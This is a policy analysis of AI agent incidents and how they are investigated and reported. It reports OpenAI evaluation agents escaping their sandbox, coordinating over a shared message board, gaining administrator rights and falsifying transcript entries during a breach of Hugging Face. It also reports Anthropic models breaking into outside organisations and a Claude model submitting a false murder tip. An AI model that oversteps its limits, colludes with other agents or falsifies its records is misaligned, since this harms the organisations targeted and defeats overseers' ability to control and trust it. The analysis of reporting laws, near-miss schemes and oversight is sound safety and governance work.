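Neither report establishes how much training contributed. OpenAI says the agents that set up the July message board came from a model trained while such boards and unauthorised internet access were already available. Training may therefore have rewarded agents for using them. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but investigating this was out of scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants future independent investigations to examine whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and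 whether the developer's remedies address its causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

No outsider examined why the warnings of May and June had so little effect, although this part of the incident bears most directly on OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response and is reviewing its procedures separately. The joint report covers the agents' actions in detail but contains very little about how the company managed them.

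OpenAI's timeline contains an unplanned test of one practice. After the alert of 5 July, the company removed the login that the agents had shared, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were back online. The safeguard failed within about a day against the same kind of agents doing the same kind of task, which makes this better evidence about whether it works than a single case usually is.

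### The data an investigation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an agent incident into system factors, such as how the developer trained the model; contextual factors, such as the task and the instructions; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. The Hugging Face breach probably involved all three: a model trained to be persistent, tasks that were impossible, and a mistaken belief about the scorer. To tell such causes apart, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used.

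Wijk and colleagues had unusually good activity logs. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that the logs covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. But most transcripts were missing small portions, and none showed when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing.

The agents could also have tampered with the evidence. Over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, in which an agent made it appear that it had run a different command from the one it ran. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but cannot rule it out. To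 have reliable evidence after an incident, developers should keep their logs where the agents they are monitoring cannot change them.

No one could read all this material in six days, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time. In one case it summarised an agent's change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model was lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Their counts of messages and agents are easier to check than their descriptions of what the agents were trying to do.

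Investigators had more limited access to the system. OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the internal model, citing intellectual property. It had also stopped all use of the model on 25 July, four days before the investigators first arrived, and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most direct way to test a cause, which is to rerun the same model with one condition changed. For example, investigators could have replaced the impossible tasks with solvable ones to see whether the agents still tried to cheat. A developer could keep such tests possible by letting investigators run the model under supervision in a secure environment.

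OpenAI's own report is strongest on tools, describing in detail the services the agents could use, their permissions and how the company changed them. Wijk and colleagues had to request data about these systems from OpenAI. They also did not set out to assess whether OpenAI's usual safeguards would have stopped the attack, although they think the filters it normally uses against cyberattacks would have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI also claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Replaying the recorded actions through those safeguards could test both claims.

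The October cases are much harder for outsiders to analyse. Anthropic did not name the organisations affected, partly because some of them asked it not to. It said that Claude appeared to have written the murder tip as example content for the task, not to mislead anyone. According to Geo News, the instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms. A contextual factor and a cognitive error are therefore both plausible, and a reader would need the full transcript to judge how much each contributed.

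Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate the break-ins, on broader terms than OpenAI offered. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. These terms should give METR a better chance of finding causes in training or management.

### What earlier silence was worth

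At least one model in Anthropic's evaluations broke into an outside organisation in January 2026, and others did so from April onwards. Nobody reported these incidents before July because nobody had looked for them. Until then, a reader of Anthropic's public statements could have taken the absence of reported break-ins as a sign that its evaluations were secure.

A developer's silence is stronger evidence that it had no incident when it was more likely to find and disclose one. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a developer has had a break-in of this kind. If its routine monitoring had only a 10% chance of revealing one publicly, hearing nothing lowers our estimate only to 47%. If the developer instead runs a search that would find a break-in 90% of the time and publicly reports that it found none, our estimate falls to 9%.

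A search can also miss incidents, as Anthropic's first one did. The company later extended it to 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. In October it reported that the wider search had so far found no further incidents as severe as the break-ins. This report is much better evidence than the company's silence before July, but how much better depends on how many incidents the search would miss. Anthropic could measure that by planting incidents and checking how many the search finds.

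The break-ins happened between January and July, but almost all became public after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July had prompted Anthropic to search. The publication dates therefore mainly reflect when the developers started looking, not a sudden outbreak. Anthropic's longer list also does not show that its models are more dangerous than those of a developer that has not searched.

### One evaluation partner, four break-ins

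All four known break-ins by Anthropic's models occurred in evaluations built by one outside company. Axios identifies the partner in the three July cases as Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests of AI models. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic says neither company knew about this until additional monitoring revealed it.

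If the same misunderstanding lay behind all four break-ins, they are closer to one observation of how Anthropic supervised an evaluation partner than to four independent failures of its safety practices. The evidence about the models is more independent, because four different models attacked real systems once they were connected. But the models came from the same developer and faced similar tests, so their behaviour probably had shared causes. The 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face are an extreme example of such dependence, because they recruited and instructed one another.

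Sharing a partner can also distort comparisons between developers. Suppose one company sets up the cybersecurity tests for three developers and makes the same networking error in each. An incident database could then list three developers with security failures, while a fourth that ran its own tests would look safer. A researcher who treated the three failures as independent would conclude that weak isolation was widespread, when one company's error had caused all three.

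Anthropic now asks evaluators to run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default and to verify this before each one begins, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The requirement applies to outside evaluators as well as its own staff. If they record every check, including those that find a machine connected by mistake, Anthropic will learn how often such errors occur before an agent can exploit them. Incident reports should also name the evaluator and the test environment, so that researchers can tell when several incidents share a cause.

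## Which incidents the law requires developers to report

The break-ins of 2026 became public because Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose them. A law that requires companies to report some incidents could produce a more complete record than voluntary disclosure does. How much researchers can learn from that record depends on which incidents the law covers and what the authority releases. The Hugging Face breach is a good test case because California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it, while OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union.

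| | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or certain deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised totals every year from 2027 |
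| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same developers, if the model has a link to New York | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised totals every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the companies that provide the systems | Death or other serious harm | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | No regular figures required |
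| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The companies that provide the models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office | No regular figures required |
| Moran bill (proposed) | Developers of models that the US Department of Commerce designates | Dangerous capabilities, evasion of oversight, access to or theft of model weights | 7 days | Department of Commerce | Not settled |

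### California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
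3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The first and third forms do not cover the Hugging Face breach because nobody was hurt. The second fits the agents' conduct quite well, since the definition of catastrophic risk includes both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. However, no known damage from the breach came close to $1 billion.

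The fourth form is the closest match. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts. The law excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is therefore wrong that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Whether the breach was reportable probably depends on the words "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the law does not explain further.

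Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He did not publicly explain which words in the law excluded it. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so he may not have known about the falsified entries. The office later told Mission Local only that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

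California's lawmakers had considered requiring developers to report more incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that they weakened a provision on hacking so that it applies only when someone is physically harmed. The law's section on whistleblowers still uses a broader definition, which counts theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it only damages property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but not what their employer must report.

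New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by *A. 9449*, adopts California's reporting definition almost word for word, so it would also exclude the Hugging Face breach if New York's officials read the definition the same way. An earlier version would have required developers to report even events that had only the potential for serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press.

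The two states differ mainly in their deadlines. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. A developer in New York therefore can't extend the deadline by delaying a formal conclusion. In both states, a developer that never looks for incidents is unlikely to have any to report.

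Both laws specify only four items for a report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The authorities may ask for more, but a report with only these items would not show when the developer discovered the incident, which safeguard failed, or how many agent runs had taken place. Even with every such report, a researcher could not calculate an incident rate or measure how long detection took.

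Few researchers will get to read the incident reports, because both states exempt them from their public-records laws. Large developers must also send each state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential too. Members of the public can report incidents through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the office is only required to review reports from developers.

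Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million that fail to report can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face these penalties.

### The European Union's two duties

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares this definition with those in other laws. Companies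 have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other harms.

In January 2026, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz expected the guidelines for these reports to take effect in August (*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 73 will therefore probably produce no reports before the end of 2027.

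Article 55 separately requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. The EU's Code of Practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach".

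Those words describe the Hugging Face breach well. The Act's own definition is also easier to meet than California's, because serious harm to property counts without any dollar threshold. It is debatable whether copying four private code repositories amounts to serious harm, and whether the duty covers unreleased models, such as the OpenAI model behind about 95% of the agents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, states that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. The notification does not prove that the breach met the EU definition, since a cautious company may report an event even when it has no duty to.

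Even when an event is clearly reportable, authorities can disagree about how many incidents it represents. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the draft Article 73 guidelines for treating each incident as having one cause, in one system, at one time. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 agents took part over three days, and related attacks hit other targets. An authority that counts each affected organisation will record more incidents than one that counts each failed test. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem because no standard specifies when one incident ends and another begins, or whether a recurring failure counts once or many times.

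### The federal position

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would require developers to report models that try to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even if no one is harmed, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The attack on Hugging Face began 16 days after the bill was introduced. The bill would probably have covered the breach if the Department of Commerce had already designated the models involved.

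The bill also covers dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help attack critical infrastructure. A developer might therefore have to report a worrying test result even though nothing had gone wrong. The Department would need to count such findings separately from incidents, or its incident totals would rise whenever developers tested their models more thoroughly.

Two other proposals differ on whether reporting should be compulsory. A House discussion draft would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the draft's requirements (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill with a voluntary reporting system (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

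The House draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years, which could interrupt the data collection that California and New York are about to begin. The states' own laws could cause a similar break, because both let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule once the state has approved that rule. New York would still require copies of the federal reports but California would not, so California's count of reported incidents could fall simply because developers had started reporting to the federal government.

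The White House has demanded reports without waiting for Congress. On 4 October, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its tasks include reviewing how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and other failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Days later, after Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had submitted visa applications and a false murder tip, the Force said developers must report security breaches immediately and repair the harm.

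The Force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing Axios, notes that the Force named no sanctions and no way of checking compliance. The demand would clearly have covered the Hugging Face breach. It is less clear whether the demand covers the murder tip, since the Claude model used a public form and did not break into anything.

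MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that on 17 October Clayton described a reporting process as a central priority, and that the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements. This suggests the Force's earlier demand was not yet an enforceable rule. The Force has 120 days to submit recommendations, so they are due by 1 February 2027. MeriTalk, citing *The New York Times*, also dates the visa applications to between May and August 2026, which supports the shorter of the two possible delays before Anthropic reported the August forms.

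### What a harm threshold leaves out

Except for its clause on deception, California's definition leaves out incidents that fall below a threshold of harm. Statisticians call data with this kind of cut-off truncated. Thecut-off makes it very difficult to tell whether safeguards work, as an invented example shows.

Suppose developer C's agents try to leave their test environment 1,000 times in a year, and its safeguards stop 990 of the attempts. Developer D's agents try 20 times, and its safeguards stop ten. Each developer has ten escapes. If one escape in 100 causes serious harm and the law covers only serious harm, each developer has about a 90% chance of having nothing to report that year. The regulator would most likely receive no reports from either, although C's safeguards stop 99% of attempts and D's stop only 50%.

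Requiring developers to report every escape would not solve this, because C and D would each report ten. The regulator can tell them apart only if it also learns about the blocked attempts, which are near misses. It would also need to know the number of agent runs, since C may have had more attempts only because it ran more agents.

Truncation also makes improvement hard to detect. If D's safeguards improved enough to stop 90% of attempts instead of 50%, its escapes would fall from ten a year to two, and its expected number of serious incidents from one in ten years to one in 50. By the time anyone could see this change in the reports, D would have replaced its models and safeguards many times.

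Whether an escape causes serious harm depends partly on luck. An agent that breaks into a company hosting datasets may injure nobody, while the same agent might endanger patients if it broke into a hospital. The safeguard failed equally in both cases, but a law with a harm threshold would probably require developers to report only the second.

### Whether near misses should be reportable

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, wants the law to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main reason is that reporting laws contributed little to what the public knows about the incidents of 2026. The public learned of these incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that were attacked, and the developers themselves. GovAI also argues that voluntary investigations have produced concrete lessons, but that their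 limited scope left important questions unanswered. It therefore wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that developers fix what went wrong.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, prefers voluntary channels for lower-severity events and precursors. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that a broad reporting duty would produce so many reports that officials might overlook the serious ones. It also argues that companies would interpret vague definitions differently, making their reports hard to compare, and would share less with other developers if sharing a warning could trigger a legal duty to report it. Deadlines that assume a company already understands an incident's cause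 would, it argues, lead to premature, unreliable reports.

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal with a similar division, in which reporting would be mandatory for high-consequence events, such as deaths, and voluntary for near misses.

The Forum's members would bear the cost of mandatory reporting, and its brief dates from May, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Its concern about volume is still reasonable. Sidhu and colleagues note that staff at AI companies already sort through large numbers of alerts, many of them false. But a regulator could limit the volume by asking each developer for quarterly totals of attempts, blocked attempts and agent runs, and for detailed reports on only the most serious near misses. Inconsistent definitions are a stronger argument against vague laws than against mandatory reporting,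 because companies that share information voluntarily may also use different definitions.

Getting developers to report candidly is a harder problem for GovAI's proposal. Usually only the developer can see its near misses, so a regulator would rarely notice if it left some out. A company that feared penalties could interpret the definition narrowly or keep fewer records. GovAI therefore recommends testing safe harbors, which legally protect companies that report early and honestly. Companies can be more candid when they share information voluntarily, but under the Forum's current agreement that information goes to competing developers, not to regulators or independent researchers.

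Either system would also depend on communication within the company. OpenAI's leaders could hardly have reported the warning signs of May and June, because those signs had not reached them. A legal definition might have given staff a clearer reason to pass them on. OpenAI has since called for strengthening SB 53, according to Mission Local.

### What the authorities have published

No authority appears to have published figures from any of these reporting duties by December 2026. California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. Few other countries are likely to publish such figures soon. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August and found that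 fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

California's report will contain only anonymised totals for incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, so readers will not be able to link an incident to a developer's safety practices. If a total is zero, they will not know whether developers had no reportable incidents, failed to notice them, judged them to be below the threshold or ignored the law. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. California could make a zero more informative by asking each developer to confirm in writing that it had searched for incidents and found none, and by publishing how many had done so.

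## How confidential near-miss reporting works and what developers share now

The reporting laws do not cover most near misses at AI developers, so other companies and researchers learn of them only if someone chooses to share the information. US aviation has had a voluntary scheme for reporting near misses since 1976, and people who want a scheme for AI often model it on that one. But the aviation scheme draws on a very large number of reporters, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers.

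### How the aviation scheme works

In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and flew into a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA still runs this system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the FAA funds it.

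Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and descends below the assigned altitude, but nothing worse happens. The pilot sends NASA a form describing the event, with a separate strip for a name and telephone number. Air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and dispatchers can file reports too. Many do so partly because the FAA waives some penalties for people who report promptly. NASA does not keep reports of accidents or crimes confidential.

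Analysts, most of them experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, first check whether the report describes a hazard that needs fixing quickly. They combine reports of the same event, such as the pilot's and the controller's. If something is unclear, an analyst phones the pilot, which is possible only because NASA still has the pilot's name. NASA then returns the strip to the pilot as proof of filing and keeps no record of the name. The analysts also remove details that could identify anyone, such as the airline and the exact date, or make them less specific.

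NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them, such as the FAA, a manufacturer or an airport, but cannot order them to act. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database of the anonymised reports. Its analysts search the database on behalf of investigators and researchers who request it.

NASA warns users that the number of reports on a problem does not show how common the problem is. Reporting is voluntary, and people's reasons for reporting vary with the type of event, their job and recent news. As with the AI incident databases, the count is at best a minimum for the number of events that occurred.

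Flight recorders supply the denominator that pilots' reports lack. Many US airlines collect recorder data from routine flights and contribute it to a shared programme. Analysts can search all the recorded flights for a defined event, such as an aircraft approaching the runway too fast, and divide the count by the number of landings to get a rate. A pilot's report may explain why the crew came in too fast, which the recorder data cannot do.

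### Who should receive the reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes each system by seven design choices. The table lists these choices for ASRS.

| Design choice | Options | ASRS |
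|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Aviation staff report to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mainly safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mainly hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
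| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database |

The fourth choice distinguishes stages that an AI developer could record separately. A flaw in the software that isolates agents is a hazard. It becomes what Wei and Heim call a "situation" once agents run on that software. If an agent gets through the flaw but a second barrier stops it, the developer has had a near miss.

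Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency if it expects to be fined for them. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and another in which citizens' reports can lead to audits. The same reasoning favours sending voluntary reports to a body with no power to punish, as in aviation.

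Anonymous reports protect the reporter better than confidential ones, but they can be weaker evidence. The analyst cannot ask the reporter which safeguard failed or how many agents were running, and may not realise that two reports describe the same event. A confidential scheme allows follow-up questions and makes duplicate reports easier to spot, if people trust the recipient with their identity.

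Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people, because each group sees different events. They cite a study that estimated that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

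The nine case studies describe what established industries do. They are a reasonable source of options for AI, but they don't show which designs prevent the most accidents or whether the options will work as well in AI.

### What AI developers share now

Demand for such a channel is considerable. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked possible projects with help from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, and information and incident sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the partner in the evaluations during which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations.

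The main existing channel is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The forum lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving evaluations or preparing for incidents.

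The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets on prompts that could serve both harmless and dangerous purposes in biology and cybersecurity. But the update does not give the number of items shared or the number of members who contributed, and it does not identify a specific safeguard that changed as a result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often members share warnings.

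According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, OpenAI confirmed that it uses the Forum to share information about competitors who train models on the outputs of American ones. All the members lose money to such copying, so they have a reason to cooperate. Reporting a near miss is less attractive because the company has to tell its rivals about its own mistake.

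The agreement's scope also suits failures of safety practice poorly. An agent's escape from a test environment could count as a dangerous capability, since that category includes model autonomy. But no category seems to cover on-call staff looking at a warning and letting the test continue, as happened at OpenAI in June. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the agreement more than a year before the Hugging Face breach, yet it was OpenAI's public announcement that prompted Anthropic to search its records.

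In October 2026, the US government offered developers a second channel. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, worked with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to publish ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The document uses "super intelligence" (SI), the administration's term for AI.

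The National Law Review sets out its two main definitions. In an "SI control incident", one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise operator policies, controls or security measures that define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

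An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An agent that sends out passwords because it followed instructions on a malicious web page has therefore not caused a control incident, although it may well have caused an ordinary cybersecurity incident. To classify an event, a developer has to find out why the agent acted, which may take longer than finding out what it did.

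Unlike California's law, these definitions do not require anyone to have suffered serious harm. They clearly cover the Hugging Face breach, and probably also the false murder tip that a Claude model submitted, since the document's examples include unauthorised communication with outsiders. But they leave room for judgement, so if an agent tries a blocked connection once and gives up, one developer may record a near miss and another may ignore it.

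Under the incident practices issued by NIST, the NSA and CISA, developers should first meet their legal reporting duties, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, including what the agent did without permission and why. They should also give affected organisations a timeline and transcripts. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should also inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

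Two of the technical recommendations could produce better data on near misses. One is that developers place "canaries", traps that raise an alert when an agent goes somewhere it should not. The other is that investigators have access to the actions that safeguards rejected. A developer that kept records of all rejected actions, not only those relevant to a known incident, could count the attempts its safeguards had blocked.

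NIST is not a regulator, so it is a more promising recipient of voluntary reports than an agency that can impose fines. But it is part of the Department of Commerce, which would receive the mandatory reports under the Moran bill. If the bill passes, developers may want a guarantee that NIST will not share their voluntary reports with colleagues who enforce the law. As of December 2026, neither NIST nor the NSA appears to have published figures on voluntary reports.

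Other schemes are at an earlier stage. NIST held a workshop in May with more than 400 participants, and its report on the event includes proposals for common reporting formats and coordinated information sharing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST plans to set up a group where organisations can exchange lessons, but MeriTalk notes that its plans have no deadlines. Workshop participants also pointed out that the prompts and records investigators need may contain sensitive information.

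The proposal closest to ASRS is a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, from a group of more than 120 technology organisations in an alliance associated with Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* says the exchange would collect confidential reports of security incidents and near misses, analyse them jointly and publish practical guidance. No single company could control its findings.

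On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. Participants would first agree on categories of incident and what to share, then work out how to exchange the information securely, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Wong also wants to learn from governments and businesses that use frontier models, because they see failures that the developers may not. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* notes that the United States and China did not sign the declaration that led to the meeting where he spoke. A pilot limited to signatories would therefore exclude the governments of the two countries where most frontier developers are based.

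### What changes with five to ten reporters

Removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides who wrote it, because thousands of other pilots could have written the same report. Each yes-or-no detail can at best halve the number of possible writers, so singling out one of 100,000 pilots takes about 17 details, while singling out one of six companies can take three. Those three might be whether the company ran the test itself, used an unreleased model, and had its agents share a server. Competitors are especially good at identifying the company, since they can rule themselves out and often employ people who used to work for the others.

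Losing one reporter also matters much more than it does in aviation. If one pilot in 100,000 stops reporting, the total barely changes. But suppose six AI developers report 80 near misses in a quarter, 30 from one company and ten from each of the others. If the company with 30 withdraws, the total drops to 50, and the industry appears to have cut its near misses by more than a third. A company is most likely to withdraw when it has something embarrassing to report, so the missing reports will probably differ from the rest.

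To learn from an escape, other developers need to know how the agents got out, but that description could also help an attacker or show competitors how the reporting company trains its models. OpenAI withheld some details of its training even from the investigators it had invited. Pilots rarely have this problem, because airlines fly the same few types of aircraft under the same published rules.

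### Possible remedies

An independent intermediary could collect near-miss reports from developers, as NASA does from pilots. It would know which company had filed a report and could ask questions, but would keep the answers from competitors and regulators. It could also issue warnings without describing the incidents behind them, which works as well with six companies as with 100,000 pilots. For example, it could tell every developer to check whether its agents were leaving messages for one another on shared servers, without saying where this had happened.

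An OpenAI team had seen agents doing this in late May 2026. If the team had told an intermediary, and the intermediary's warning had led Anthropic to search its records, the search might have begun up to eight weeks earlier. We can't know whether Anthropic would have taken an anonymous warning as seriously as news of an actual break-in.

The intermediary would need analysts who understand how frontier developers work, and many people with that knowledge have worked for a developer or own shares in one. The analysts would also have to choose which reports to examine, because safeguards may block thousands of actions a day. CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) recommends prioritizing near misses that could have had the most severe outcomes and exploring the use of language models to sort reports. The errors GPT-5.6 Sol made in the Hugging Face investigation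 suggest that people should check how at least a sample of the reports were sorted.

Delaying publication gives a company time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. This works well for a software bug, but agents' tendency to look for ways around restrictions may have no quick fix. After a six-month delay, other developers may also be reading about a model that its owner has already replaced. The intermediary could send the short warning at once and publish the full account later, although a late account can still identify the company.

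Aggregate figures can still reveal individual companies' numbers. If only two developers report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Even with six, a developer can closely estimate the largest company's figure if that company accounts for most of the total. For example, if company A had 85 of 100 near misses and company B had ten, B can work out that A had at most 90. Statistical offices often withhold business figures for these reasons, and applying their rules to frontier developers could leave very little to publish.

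Pooled near-miss rates can mislead even when every developer honestly reports its near misses and number of agent runs. Suppose company E has one near miss per 1,000 runs, company F has ten, and each accounts for half of all runs. The pooled rate is 5.5 per 1,000. If E grows to account for 80% of runs, the pooled rate falls to 2.8, although neither company has become safer. The intermediary would notice this because it has each company's figures, but readers of the published rate would not. It could avoid misleading them by publishing the average change in companies' individual rates, provided enough companies took part to keep each one's figures hidden.

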